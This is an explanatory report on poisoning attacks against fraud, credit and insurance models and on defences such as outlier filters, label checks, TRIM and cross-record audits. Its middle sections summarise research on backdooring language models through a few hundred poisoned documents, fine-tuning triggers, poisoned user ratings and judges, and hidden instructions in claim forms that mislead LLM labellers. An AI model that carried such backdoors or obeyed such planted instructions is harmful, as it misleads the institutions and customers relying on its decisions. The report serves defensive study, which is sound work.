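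It is also unclear how much of the loss came from retraining. The detectors used features such as a customer's total transfers over the past 30 days, which the bank calculates from past transfers it believes are legitimate. For example, if a rule flags any transfer above three times the customer's average, a customer with ten past transfers averaging €200 has a limit of €600. An undetected theft of €590 raises the average to €235 and the limit to €706 without any retraining. The team compared weekly and two-weekly retraining, but did not test a model left unchanged for the whole two months, which would have separated the two effects.

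### Training on simulated frauds

The team defends the detector by training it on such frauds before an attacker attempts them. At each retraining, the bank trains a preliminary model and picks legitimate transfers at random. It keeps each transfer's amount and time but changes details that a thief could not easily imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. If the preliminary model accepts the altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud and puts it in the training data in place of the original. The bank then trains the final model on this data.

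The table gives the sums stolen with the fast strategy and retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | No knowledge | No knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
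| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Active learning (random forest plus anomaly detector) | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |

With the defence, XGBoost almost completely stopped attackers who had partial or no knowledge. The active learning system benefited least, and in one test its losses rose by 32 per cent. The defence mostly worked by blocking the first theft. Attackers who got past it could still increase their thefts, sometimes faster than before. Attackers with full knowledge still went undetected, although they stole less.

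False positives rose by 13 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. A detector that wrongly flags 500 transfers a day would instead wrongly flag about 570 to 910, and each extra alert takes an investigator's time or delays an honest customer. Standard adversarial training did not consistently help. Nor did a filter for unusual records, because the attacker's transfers resemble the victims' own.

Another way to interrupt the loop is to investigate some payments that the model passed. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes using random audits of this kind to decide when a company may let a model approve or block payments alone. In tests with simulated audits on three public datasets, the method automated 67 to 84 per cent of decisions, while people still reviewed 24 to 46 per cent of cases. Too few audits delayed automation because evidence built up more slowly,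 while too many added to the workload.

Deng's aim was safe automation, but random audits would also help against poisoning. If a bank audits 1 per cent of unflagged payments, it has a 26 per cent chance of picking at least one of 30 hidden frauds. At 5 per cent, the chance is 79 per cent. The audit works only if the auditor finds out whether each payment was fraudulent and records the answer correctly.

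### When the investigator's verdict is false

Paladini and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with labels because the bank assigns them. But a bribed investigator could assign false labels, and outsiders have already bribed support workers at Coinbase and Amazon. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists realistic ways to carry out a label-only attack, including through an employee at a data provider who can edit labels but not features. An honest investigator can also record a false verdict. If a fraudster has taken over a customer's phone number, the investigator's call may reach the fraudster, who confirms that the payment was genuine.

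A false verdict releases the payment, so the model's flag no longer protects the victim. It also puts the wrong label on the flagged case.

How much this matters depends on how the bank uses the verdicts. Dal Pozzolo's team found that pooling them with other labels made the alerts less precise, because the other labels vastly outnumber them. Fifteen days of verdicts cover 1,500 cards, while eight days of ordinary payments produce more than a million records. The team therefore trained one model on the verdicts and another on the older labels, then averaged their scores. This improved the alerts but gave the small set of human verdicts half the weight.

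In an invented example, 40 of 1,500 recent alerts involve payments to newly opened online shops, and 30 of those 40 are frauds.

| | Risk from verdict model | Risk from older labels | Average | Flagged above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts honest | 30 of 40 = 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 12 frauds wrongly closed as genuine | 18 of 40 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | No |

Twelve false verdicts, or 0.8 per cent of the total, are enough to stop the bank from flagging these payments. Later frauds at new shops pass without investigation, and the bank records them as genuine unless customers dispute them, so the bribed investigator no longer has to do anything.

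The scheme is harder if the bank assigns alerts at random. With ten investigators, each would see about three of the 30 frauds. If one investigator closed those three, the verdict rate would be 27 in 40 and the average risk 0.56, so the bank would keep flagging the payments. Customers' disputes also help because they later contradict the false verdicts, but accomplices who lend their own cards will not complain. Simulated frauds give less protection because they add correctly labelled examples to the training data but leave the false verdicts in place.

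*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tests a similar attack on malware detectors, many of which learn from labels supplied by antivirus programs. The attackers made files that antivirus software mislabelled, and the detectors learned from the wrong labels. The goal was to get 30 chosen malware files accepted and 30 chosen harmless files blocked. Targeted poisoning worked when a single antivirus product supplied the labels. A bank that relies on one investigator's labels has a similar weakness, although a person and an antivirus program make different mistakes.

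### Stronger poisoning and newer evasion attacks

Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a 2021–22 master's thesis from the Milan group, reports larger thefts by poisoning. It improves on an earlier attack by Monti by combining several models into one Oracle and letting the attacker change more details of each transfer. Against detectors retrained every two weeks, a cautious attacker with full knowledge stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 victims through transfers within Italy. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in €70,000 to €175,000. An attacker with partial knowledge faced detection rates of 0 to 50 per cent, while Monti's attack had always faced rates above 58 per cent. These results also come from simulations, and the assumption that nobody complains is even harder to accept when losses reach €170,000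 per victim.

Two newer studies test evasion rather than poisoning. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks like the Milan group's are hard to carry out on a large scale, because putting malware on every victim's device is much harder than stealing or cloning cards. Their attacker has a supply of stolen cards and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program chooses the details it can control, such as the amount, submits the payment and learns from whether it passes. It does not need the cardholder's history. The frauds do not have to look normal to a person, because investigators see only the most suspicious payments. The attack was effective on three datasets against two detection systems.

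Lunghi and colleagues note that a successful fraud pattern may stop working once the bank updates its model. Retraining therefore threatens their attacker, while Paladini's attacker depends on it. The difference is probably whether the bank discovers the fraud. Owners of stolen cards tend to dispute the payments, so the next model trains on correct labels.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested evasion on four public datasets and found that results depended heavily on which fields an attacker could change. On online payments, an attack that could alter any field produced an average of 94 valid records that changed the model's decision. When the attacker could alter only fields a real customer controls, the average fell to about four. On loan applications, the same restriction still left about 2,800, because the model relied on details borrowers supply themselves. An insider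 who can edit credit-bureau data or internal risk scores would not face this restriction.

Adversarial training was the strongest defence tested for neural networks on three of the four datasets. On the loan data, a model trained this way ranked bad loans about as well under attack as an undefended model did without an attack. These results are limited evidence about poisoning, because each model stayed fixed while the attacker changed new cases.

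Companies nevertheless want detectors that adapt. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that combines scores from several risk models, adjusts to changing fraudsters and works within a limit on how many orders people can investigate. It uses records of past orders and their outcomes, so its decisions also depend on whether the recorded outcomes are true.

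## Poisoned fine-tuning data in language models that make decisions

The fraud detectors in those studies use amounts, dates and account details. But much of a bank's or insurer's information about a case is text, such as an accident description, a letter of complaint or an investigator's notes. A language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, can read such a document and return a decision. Whoever supplies the examples used to fine-tune the model can influence that decision, much as a clerk who codes loans can influence a scorecard.

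### How a language model becomes a classifier

The quickest method requires no training. Staff write an instruction, such as "Does this claim need an investigator? Answer yes or no", and add the text of the claim. Software then converts the model's reply into a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) recommends this method when labelled data is scarce.

The other method is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. According to *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), people commonly download a ready-made model from a public library and fine-tune it on labelled texts, often from the internet. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned a model to sort security alerts. A language model normally assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, but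 they limited the choice to two symbols, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious, and trained the model only on how well it predicted that final symbol.

The usual measure of error in fine-tuning is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The error is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 3.0, about 60 times as large, when p is 0.05. An example that contradicts the model's current prediction therefore changes the model far more than one that matches it, which helps explain why a few false examples can matter.

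Fine-tuning sets can be small because the model has already learned the language. Karlsen and Eilertsen, for example, started with 1,000 alerts. At an insurer, adjusters and complaint handlers would probably write or choose the examples, perhaps in a shared file that lacks the protections of a payment ledger.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining, when a model first learns from raw text. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally learn from more text, so the standard training set grew from about 12 billion tokens (words or word fragments) for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. They scattered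 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

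Their separate fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an insider could do. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a three-word phrase followed the request. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German at a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

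For the language switch, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula S = (2/n)^(c^b), where S is the success rate, n the size of the fine-tuning set, b the number of poisoned examples and c a constant of about 0.9. As b grows, c^b shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1, whatever the value of n. Under this formula, an 80% success rate takes only about a sixth more poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 than in a set of 1,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered much more than the size of the set. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

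### Why a fixed number suits an insider

Suppose a complaints handler writes five fine-tuning examples a week, or 60 in 12 weeks. If a backdoor requires 6 per cent of the data, those 60 are enough for a set of 1,000, but a set of 100,000 requires 6,000, which would take the handler more than 20 years to write. If a backdoor requires about 60 examples whatever the size of the set, 12 weeks are enough for both, and the institution can't protect itself just by collecting more honest examples.

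Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding correctly labelled examples can strengthen a backdoor. In one test, they trained an image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of them "7". This rose to 60.5 per cent when they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. Without these clean pictures, the classifier could predict the false label from either the digit's shape or the patch. The clean pictures ruled out the shape, so the classifier linked the label to the patch.

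Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. They trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and it never showed the planted behaviour, which was to answer in German when the prompt contained a certain name. When they added 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time. An auditor who tests a supplier's batch by training a model on it alone might therefore find nothing wrong.

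Souly and colleagues did not test a model that sorts claims, alerts or applications. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive all the further training that commercial models receive. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

The fixed count also comes from attacks whose trigger never appeared in the clean data, so no clean example contradicted the poisoned ones. An insider who wants a model to approve every claim from one garage has a harder task if the fine-tuning set also contains honest decisions on that garage's claims. The ratio of false to honest examples then probably matters, as it did for the clerk who relabelled loans.

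### Tests on decisions

A limited search of research papers found no test of poisoned fine-tuning in a language model that decides on credit, insurance claims or fraud. Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks on financial AI covers language models under prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the text a running system reads.

The closest test is Karlsen and Eilertsen's work on security alerts, which, like fraud alerts, require a decision to dismiss or escalate. Karlsen and Eilertsen created 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, falsely labeled "benign". They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion.

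| Model | Accuracy on validation alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team that downloads the poisoned model from a stranger, sees accuracy rise from 18 to 83 per cent, and has no clean version for comparison. But 85 per cent of the original alerts were benign, so a model that dismissed every alert would be right about 85 per cent of the time. They do not report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, so the models may have learned a rule about Alice or may have dismissed nearly everything. They acknowledge that the alerts were also much simpler than real ones.

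In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10 per cent of the training data for a small Llama-family classifier that decides whether a text is safe, a decision online platforms make constantly. When the trigger was present, the share of unsafe texts the classifier passed as safe rose from 45 to 83 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed at about 93 per cent, so a routine accuracy check would not have detected the poisoning.

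Their main experiments concern AI judges, language models that mark other models' answers. In one setting, a dishonest annotator could alter both texts and marks but could not choose which records to poison. The judge then gave the top mark to 25 per cent of the attacker's answers when the trigger was a rare word, up from 0, and to 85 per cent when it was a writing style, up from 14. An attacker who could also choose the records raised the rare-word figure to 94 per cent. The team poisoned 10,000 of 100,000 examples, far more than one annotator could write. Poisoning 1 per cent also worked for the strongest attacker, but that is still 1,000 examples.

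### Poisoned instructions and user feedback

Some institutions may want a model to write as well as decide, for example by summarising a claim for the adjuster. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested poison that needs no trigger and instead targets one type of task. The researchers added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones so that models would insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever they wrote a poem or story. Under the most effective version of the attack, 11 of 12 models did so more than 70 per cent of the time. The average across all versions was 39 per cent. The inserted words appeared in under 0.5 per cent of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard tests hardly changed.

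Sun and colleagues chose creative writing because poison in multiple-choice or mathematical tasks would be easy to notice. A wrong decision on an insurance claim may be harder to spot than a wrong sum, because deciding a claim often takes judgement.

Some companies retrain their models on users' ratings, so an attacker can also poison a model by rating its answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access. The user tells the model to flip a coin and give a true answer for heads and a false one for tails, then votes for the false answer whenever it appears. After retraining on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51 per cent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 per cent. Adding the target question to the coin-flip prompt raised this to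 65 per cent.

The team also planted false financial headlines, such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index. The model's preference for the false version rose from 34 to 81 per cent. It was still 73 per cent when 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, which agrees with Souly's finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings on other subjects do little to counteract them.

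The attack mostly failed for facts and news in open-ended answers, although it made the model write insecure code 60 per cent of the time. The multiple-choice results are probably the better guide here, because choosing between two options is closer to what a classifier does. If a bank retrained its model on case handlers' "agree" and "disagree" clicks, a dishonest handler could attempt the same attack without having to trick the model into a wrong answer, because the model would make some mistakes on its own.

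Annotators who compare two answers can poison the data by marking the worse one as better, as *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how to reduce the number of reversed choices an attacker needs. This method works best when there are far more comparisons than features in the model that learns from them, because many comparisons are then redundant.

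### When a language model writes the labels

Language models also replace human annotators because they are cheaper and faster. According to *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), small changes in the instructions can change the labels they give. An insider can therefore tamper with labels by editing only the instructions. Suppose an insurer has a model sort 10,000 old claims into "genuine" and "suspicious", and an employee adds an instruction to treat missing receipts as normal for claims under €1,000. If 200 labels change as a result, the records show one edit to the instructions, whereas changing the labels by hand would have left 200 edits.

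Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues with subtle edits of this sort. The edited instructions cut an AI judge's accuracy by up to 27.9 per cent in the targeted area, but the judge still performed well on the benchmark used to check it. A model trained on the judge's labels acquired the same bias. Independent evaluators rated the edited instructions as better written than the originals, so an ordinary review might approve them.

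A customer could mislead the labeller by hiding an instruction in the record. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) describes a hidden line that tells the model to skip the question and give a particular answer. In a claim form, such a line could produce the label "genuine", which would then enter the training data for the next classifier. Al Masoud and colleagues report tests in which similar attacks succeeded 50 to 68 per cent of the time on average against open models, and 27 to 44 per cent against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old. Using a committee of seven different models reduced the success rate to 10 to 19 per cent. The tests measured wrong judgements, but not their effect on a newly trained classifier.

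### Comparison with tabular models

The evidence does not clearly show that language models need fewer poisoned records than models trained on tables. In the insurance tests by Kühlem's team, the number ranged from one added record to 200 or more, depending on the dataset. The fine-tuning attacks that worked with few examples used between 10 and 100. Many researchers use far more. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) poisons 20 per cent of the data, or 5,000 of 25,000 film reviews in one dataset. The important difference is that honest records about similar borrowers weaken the effect of a few false loan outcomes, whereas clean text does little to weaken the effect of a rare trigger.

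Companies usually retrain a tabular model from scratch on stored records, so a false record keeps its influence until someone corrects it or it becomes too old to use. They can instead continue training a language model from its current state, and clean examples may then gradually remove a backdoor. In Souly's Llama tests, up to 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate of an early backdoor almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour cut the success rate to below 30 per cent, but a defender would have to know what that behaviour was. Tong and colleagues used clean fine-tuning to reduce the success rate of their strongest attack from 94 to 6 per cent.

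Other backdoors last longer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, planted through poisoned instructions, that stayed active after fine-tuning on other datasets and carried over to more than ten tasks the model had not been trained on. The subject of the clean examples may explain part of the difference, since training on an unrelated task does little to correct the planted response. If the company starts again from the original model and reuses the old fine-tuning set, the poison will work as it did the first time.

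A reviewer can read a small fine-tuning set in full, since 1,000 examples take about 17 hours at a minute each. A false label on a plainly fraudulent claim or a strange trigger word should stand out. But *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional tone of a text as the trigger, and complaints naturally vary in tone. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* combines a subtle writing style with correct labels, so a reviewer could approve each example. A backdoor in a table can similarly use an unusual combination of ordinary values, but a program can count combinations of values more easily than it can list every way in which texts might resemble each other.

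## Finding altered records and labels in the data

One person can read 1,000 fine-tuning examples in a few days, but not the 100,000 or more past cases behind a loan or fraud model. Institutions therefore need programs that pick out suspicious records for people to check. Some programs use only the values in the training data. Others also use information about each record's origin, such as who entered it and which other system recorded the same event.

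### Why most flagged records are honest

Suppose an insider has altered 100 of a bank's 100,000 training records. A detection program catches 90 per cent of altered records and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. It flags 90 altered records and 1,998 honest ones, or 2,088 in all, so only 4.3 per cent of the flagged records have been altered. At ten minutes a record, checking all the flagged records would take one person about nine weeks. The false positive rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.09 per cent for half of the flagged records to be altered ones.

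The bank could delete every flagged record without checking it. It would lose about 2 per cent of its data, which is too little to harm most models. But the unaltered records among them would tend to belong to unusual customers, such as people with irregular incomes, and the model needs those records to judge similar applicants. The bank would also still not know who had made the changes, and that person could make more before the next retraining.

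### Removing outliers

A common defence is to remove outliers, meaning records that look unlike the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind. All five follow the same procedure:

1. Work out what a normal record looks like from all the data, including any poison.
2. Score each record by how far it is from normal.
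3. Discard the highest-scoring records, which in these tests meant 5 per cent of the records with each label.
4. Train the model on the rest.

In a set of 100,000 payments that includes 1,000 frauds, step 3 would remove 4,950 legitimate payments and 50 frauds even if nobody had tampered with the data. The filters differ in how they score a record.

| Filter | What it measures | How an attacker can pass it |
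|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | Distance from the average record with the same label | Work out the permitted distance and stay inside it |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line between the two labels' averages | Work out the permitted distance and stay inside it |
| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the record | Add a cluster of similar records, which the model will then learn to fit |
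| Singular value decomposition | How far the record departs from the few patterns that account for most of the data | Add a cluster large enough to become one of the patterns |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | Add a cluster, whose members are one another's neighbours |

For example, a repaid loan of €90,000 to someone earning €12,000 a year would stand out among ordinary consumer loans. If the attacker adds ten such loans with slightly different amounts, each has nine close neighbours and the nearest-neighbour filter passes them all. The distance-to-centre filter would still catch them, because ten records barely move the average of thousands. The attacker would have to choose less extreme values to pass both filters.

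Koh and colleagues designed attacks that do both, and tested each one separately against all five filters. They added at most 3 per cent of poisoned records. When they added about 124 poisoned messages to a set of 4,137 emails, the error of a linear spam filter rose from 3 to 24 per cent. On 25,000 film reviews, the error in telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The older attacks they tried, which were not designed with a defence in mind, failed against the five filters.

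They also proved that an attacker loses little by clustering the poisoned records. For the two common kinds of linear model they studied, copies of just two poisoned records, one for each label, can produce any result that many different ones can. A bank would not stop this by deleting exact duplicates, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly.

In one attack method, the attacker first picks a model that fits the training data well but does badly on new cases, then looks for records that will lead training towards it. These records fit the bad model, so a defender who discards the records the model fits worst will keep them. Regularisation, a standard technique that limits how much any single record can change a model, can even increase the damage, because it makes the model less able to fit the few poisoned records.

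These results assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test cases and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic filters, and a person might have noticed that a poisoned email did not correspond to any real sentence. The attacks aimed to raise the model's overall error, and a bank would notice a rise from 3 to 24 per cent without any filter. Still, the results show that when an outlier filter flags nothing, this is weak evidence that nobody has designed poisoned data to evade it.

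### Checking labels against similar cases

An insider who flips labels leaves the features alone, so the records don't look unusual. A program can look for flipped labels by comparing each record with, say, the ten most similar ones and flagging it if most of them have a different label. If an insurance claim is labeled "genuine" and nine of the ten most similar claims are labeled "fraud", someone should reopen the file.

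Comparing each record's label with those of similar records works when false labels are scattered and the two outcomes look different. Defaulted loans rarely look different from repaid ones. The collections clerk in the earlier example relabelled 11 of the 30 defaults among 200 borrowers with identical features. Most neighbours of any borrower in the group have the label "repaid", so the 11 false labels pass. The check flags the 19 defaults that the clerk left alone. If the bank deleted those as errors, the group's recorded default rate would fall from 9.5 per cent to zero.

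Confident learning, which estimates label errors from predicted probabilities, handles rare outcomes better. The bank splits its records into five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict the fifth, repeating this until every record has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The bank then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the models gave that label among the records that have it. It flags a record when the predicted probability of the opposite label reaches the opposite label's threshold.

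If payments labelled "fraud" have an average predicted fraud probability of 0.60, that average is the threshold for checking payments labelled "legitimate". A "legitimate" payment with a fraud probability of 0.75 is suspect, and one with 0.40 is not. If the model gave lower probabilities, so that the average was only 0.30, the threshold would fall and the second payment would become suspect too. Counting the suspect payments under each label gives a rough estimate of how many frauds are labelled legitimate and how many legitimate payments are labelled fraud. An investigator who closes alerts for friends adds only to the frauds labelled legitimate.

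This method cannot pick out the clerk's changes either. The models would give everyone in the group a default probability of about 0.095. If the threshold for defaults were 0.12, the program would flag none of the false labels. If it were 0.08, the program would flag all 181 borrowers labelled "repaid", and only 11 of them (6 per cent) would have false labels. The models are also trained on the poisoned data, so enough poison will make their predictions agree with the false labels.

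### Measuring a record's effect on the model

Another approach measures how much a record harms the model, whether or not the record looks odd. Reject on negative impact (RONI) trains a model with and without the record and compares the two on a validation set. If the record makes the model noticeably worse, the bank rejects it. The validation set should be a trusted holdout, a set of verified cases that the bank keeps out of training and under separate control. Otherwise the comparison may depend on poisoned cases.

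Researchers developed RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), which tests a training record by measuring its effect on the model's accuracy, for spam filters. A single email containing every word in the dictionary can visibly damage a spam filter, but one loan among 100,000 won't visibly damage a lending model. With a validation set of 50 cases, a size that researchers have used, accuracy can change only in steps of 2 percentage points, so the measured effect of one record will almost always be zero. RONI also requires a separate round of training for every record it tests.

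Influence scores estimate the same effect without retraining. The usual approximation for the change in the model's error on a chosen case after removing one training record is

change ≈ (1/n) × gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵣ

where n is the number of training records. The vector gₜ describes how the error on the chosen case would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly, and gᵣ does the same for the training record. H⁻¹ is the inverse of a matrix that describes how steeply the total error curves around the trained model. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the record has taught the model something useful for that case, and removing it increases the error. A negative result means that the record has been pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

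This is most useful when someone already doubts a decision. An investigator who finds that the bank lent to an obvious fraudster can score the training records by how much each one pushed the model towards approving the loan, then check whether the top ones came from the same place. But the scores may not separate false records from true ones. Removing any one of the 181 "repaid" records in the clerk's group raises the default rate by the same 0.05 percentage points, from 19 in 200 to 19 in 199. Attackers can also use these scores, as one of the attacks by Koh and colleagues does to choose its poisoned data.

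### Trimmed regression and its test on loans and drug doses

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) designed both attacks and a defence for linear regression, which predicts a number. One dataset came from Lending Club, an American platform on which people lent to one another, and the model predicted each loan's interest rate. Another covered patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner, and the model predicted their dose. A third contained house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset and added enough poisoned records to make up between 4 and 20 per cent of the training data.

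Their strongest attack adjusts the false records one at a time, retrains the model and repeats until the damage stops growing. A simpler attack generates records with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, pushes each feature to one end of its range, and sets the outcome to whichever extreme would increase the error most. It needs only rough statistics about the data and the ability to query the model, and it runs in a fraction of a second. In one test on the loan data, it did 11 per cent more damage than the slower attack.

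At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 139 per cent for half of the patients under one type of model. At 8 per cent, the dose still changed by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. The loan model was affected less, probably because interest rates did not follow a linear pattern and the clean model was already inaccurate.

The defence, called TRIM, looks for the set of records that a single model can fit well:

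1. Pick records at random, as many as there should be honest ones, and fit a model to them.
2. Calculate how wrong that model is on every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the same number of records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat until the error stops changing.

A model that consists of a single average shows how TRIM works. Suppose five honest loans have interest rates of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 per cent and an attacker adds one at 30. If TRIM's first random choice of five loans leaves out one of those at 10, the average is 14.4. The added loan is 15.6 points from that average and the others are at most 5.4 away, so TRIM drops it. The five honest loans average 10.4, and nothing changes after that. An added loan at 12 per cent might have survived, but would have done little harm.

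TRIM kept the error within 1 per cent of the clean model's on all three datasets, for both types of model in the main comparison. Other defences did much worse on house prices, where the attack multiplied one model's error by 60. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, more than tripled the undefended model's error, and RONI raised it by 18 per cent. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and rejects those with too many outliers, helped but still left 4.7 times the clean error. Huber regression and RANSAC are meant for records that stand out from the rest, but these attackers had made their records resemble the real data.

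Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the number of poisoned records, which a bank would not know. A low guess leaves some poison in, and a high guess discards honest records. They also proved a limit on the damage. If there are n honest records and p poisoned ones, the best trimmed model fits at least n − p of the honest records with an average error no more than 1 + p/(n − p) times the clean model's. With 100,000 honest records and 100 poisoned ones, the factor is about 1.001. But the guarantee can leave out up to 100 honest records, which may be enough for an attacker who wants wrong decisions about one small group.

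Trimming also works better when a model predicts amounts than when it predicts rare outcomes. A loan-default model gives most defaulters a low probability of default, so their records have some of the largest prediction errors. A bank that trimmed its loan history would discard genuine defaults first, as the neighbour check did.

Newer tests have not changed this picture much. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that iTrim, a successor to TRIM, greatly reduced the number of warfarin patients who would get an unacceptable dose when 2 per cent of the data was poisoned. This is encouraging, but it again concerns general damage to a regression model. In the Milan study of bank transfers, a filter for unusual records did not reliably help, because the frauds resembled the victims' normal payments. Mohus and colleagues reviewed existing defences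 in 2025 and found none equipped to stop their attack, which altered how often two features occur together. They worked with image generators, so their conclusion is only indirect evidence about lending or fraud models.

A filter that uses only features and labels could not find the clerk's 11 changes, because the altered records match 170 genuine ones on both. The differences are in the records' history, and in other systems that the clerk could not edit.

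### Comparing two records of the same event

A bank can confirm a "repaid" label by checking that the money arrived in its accounts, and an insurer can at least partly check an adjuster's verdict that a claim is genuine by asking the garage to confirm the repair invoice. Such comparisons work only if the person who altered one record could not also alter the other. An audit in Connecticut shows how much these comparisons can find and how hard the findings can be to interpret.

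Connecticut collects data on traffic stops, including each driver's race and ethnicity, to detect racial profiling. In 2018 the state police found that four troopers had invented records of stops. They had fabricated hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, pay rises, promotions and special vehicles, according to CT Mirror. The tickets existed only in the police database, so no driver received one. One trooper was suspended for ten days and another for two, and the other two retired before the internal investigations ended, according to Insurance Journal's *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe* (2024).

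After journalists reported the case, researchers at the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project compared the profiling database with the court system's record of tickets. The comparison covered more than 800,000 infractions that 1,301 troopers had submitted between 2014 and 2021. The researchers looked for database entries with no matching court record, which might be invented stops, and for court records with no matching entry, which were stops the police had failed to report. In June 2023 they announced that they could not corroborate 25,966 entries, about 3 per cent of the total, and that the number of false entries might exceed 58,000.

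The mismatches also distorted the racial figures, because the unconfirmed stops were more likely to involve white drivers and the unreported ones were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Suppose troopers stop 1,000 drivers, 300 of them Black or Hispanic. If they add 50 false stops of white drivers and fail to report 20 stops of Black or Hispanic drivers, the recorded Black or Hispanic share is about 27 per cent instead of 30. A model trained on those records would learn the wrong share whatever the troopers had intended.

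The auditors then looked for troopers whose records had the worst problems. To be counted, a trooper had to have more than eight suspect records in one year, and these had to make up more than 20 per cent of the trooper's records for that year. According to Government Technology's *Critics Question Quality of Connecticut Ticket Data Probe* (2024), 130 current and former officers met both criteria. The audit did not try to establish whether anyone had acted deliberately.

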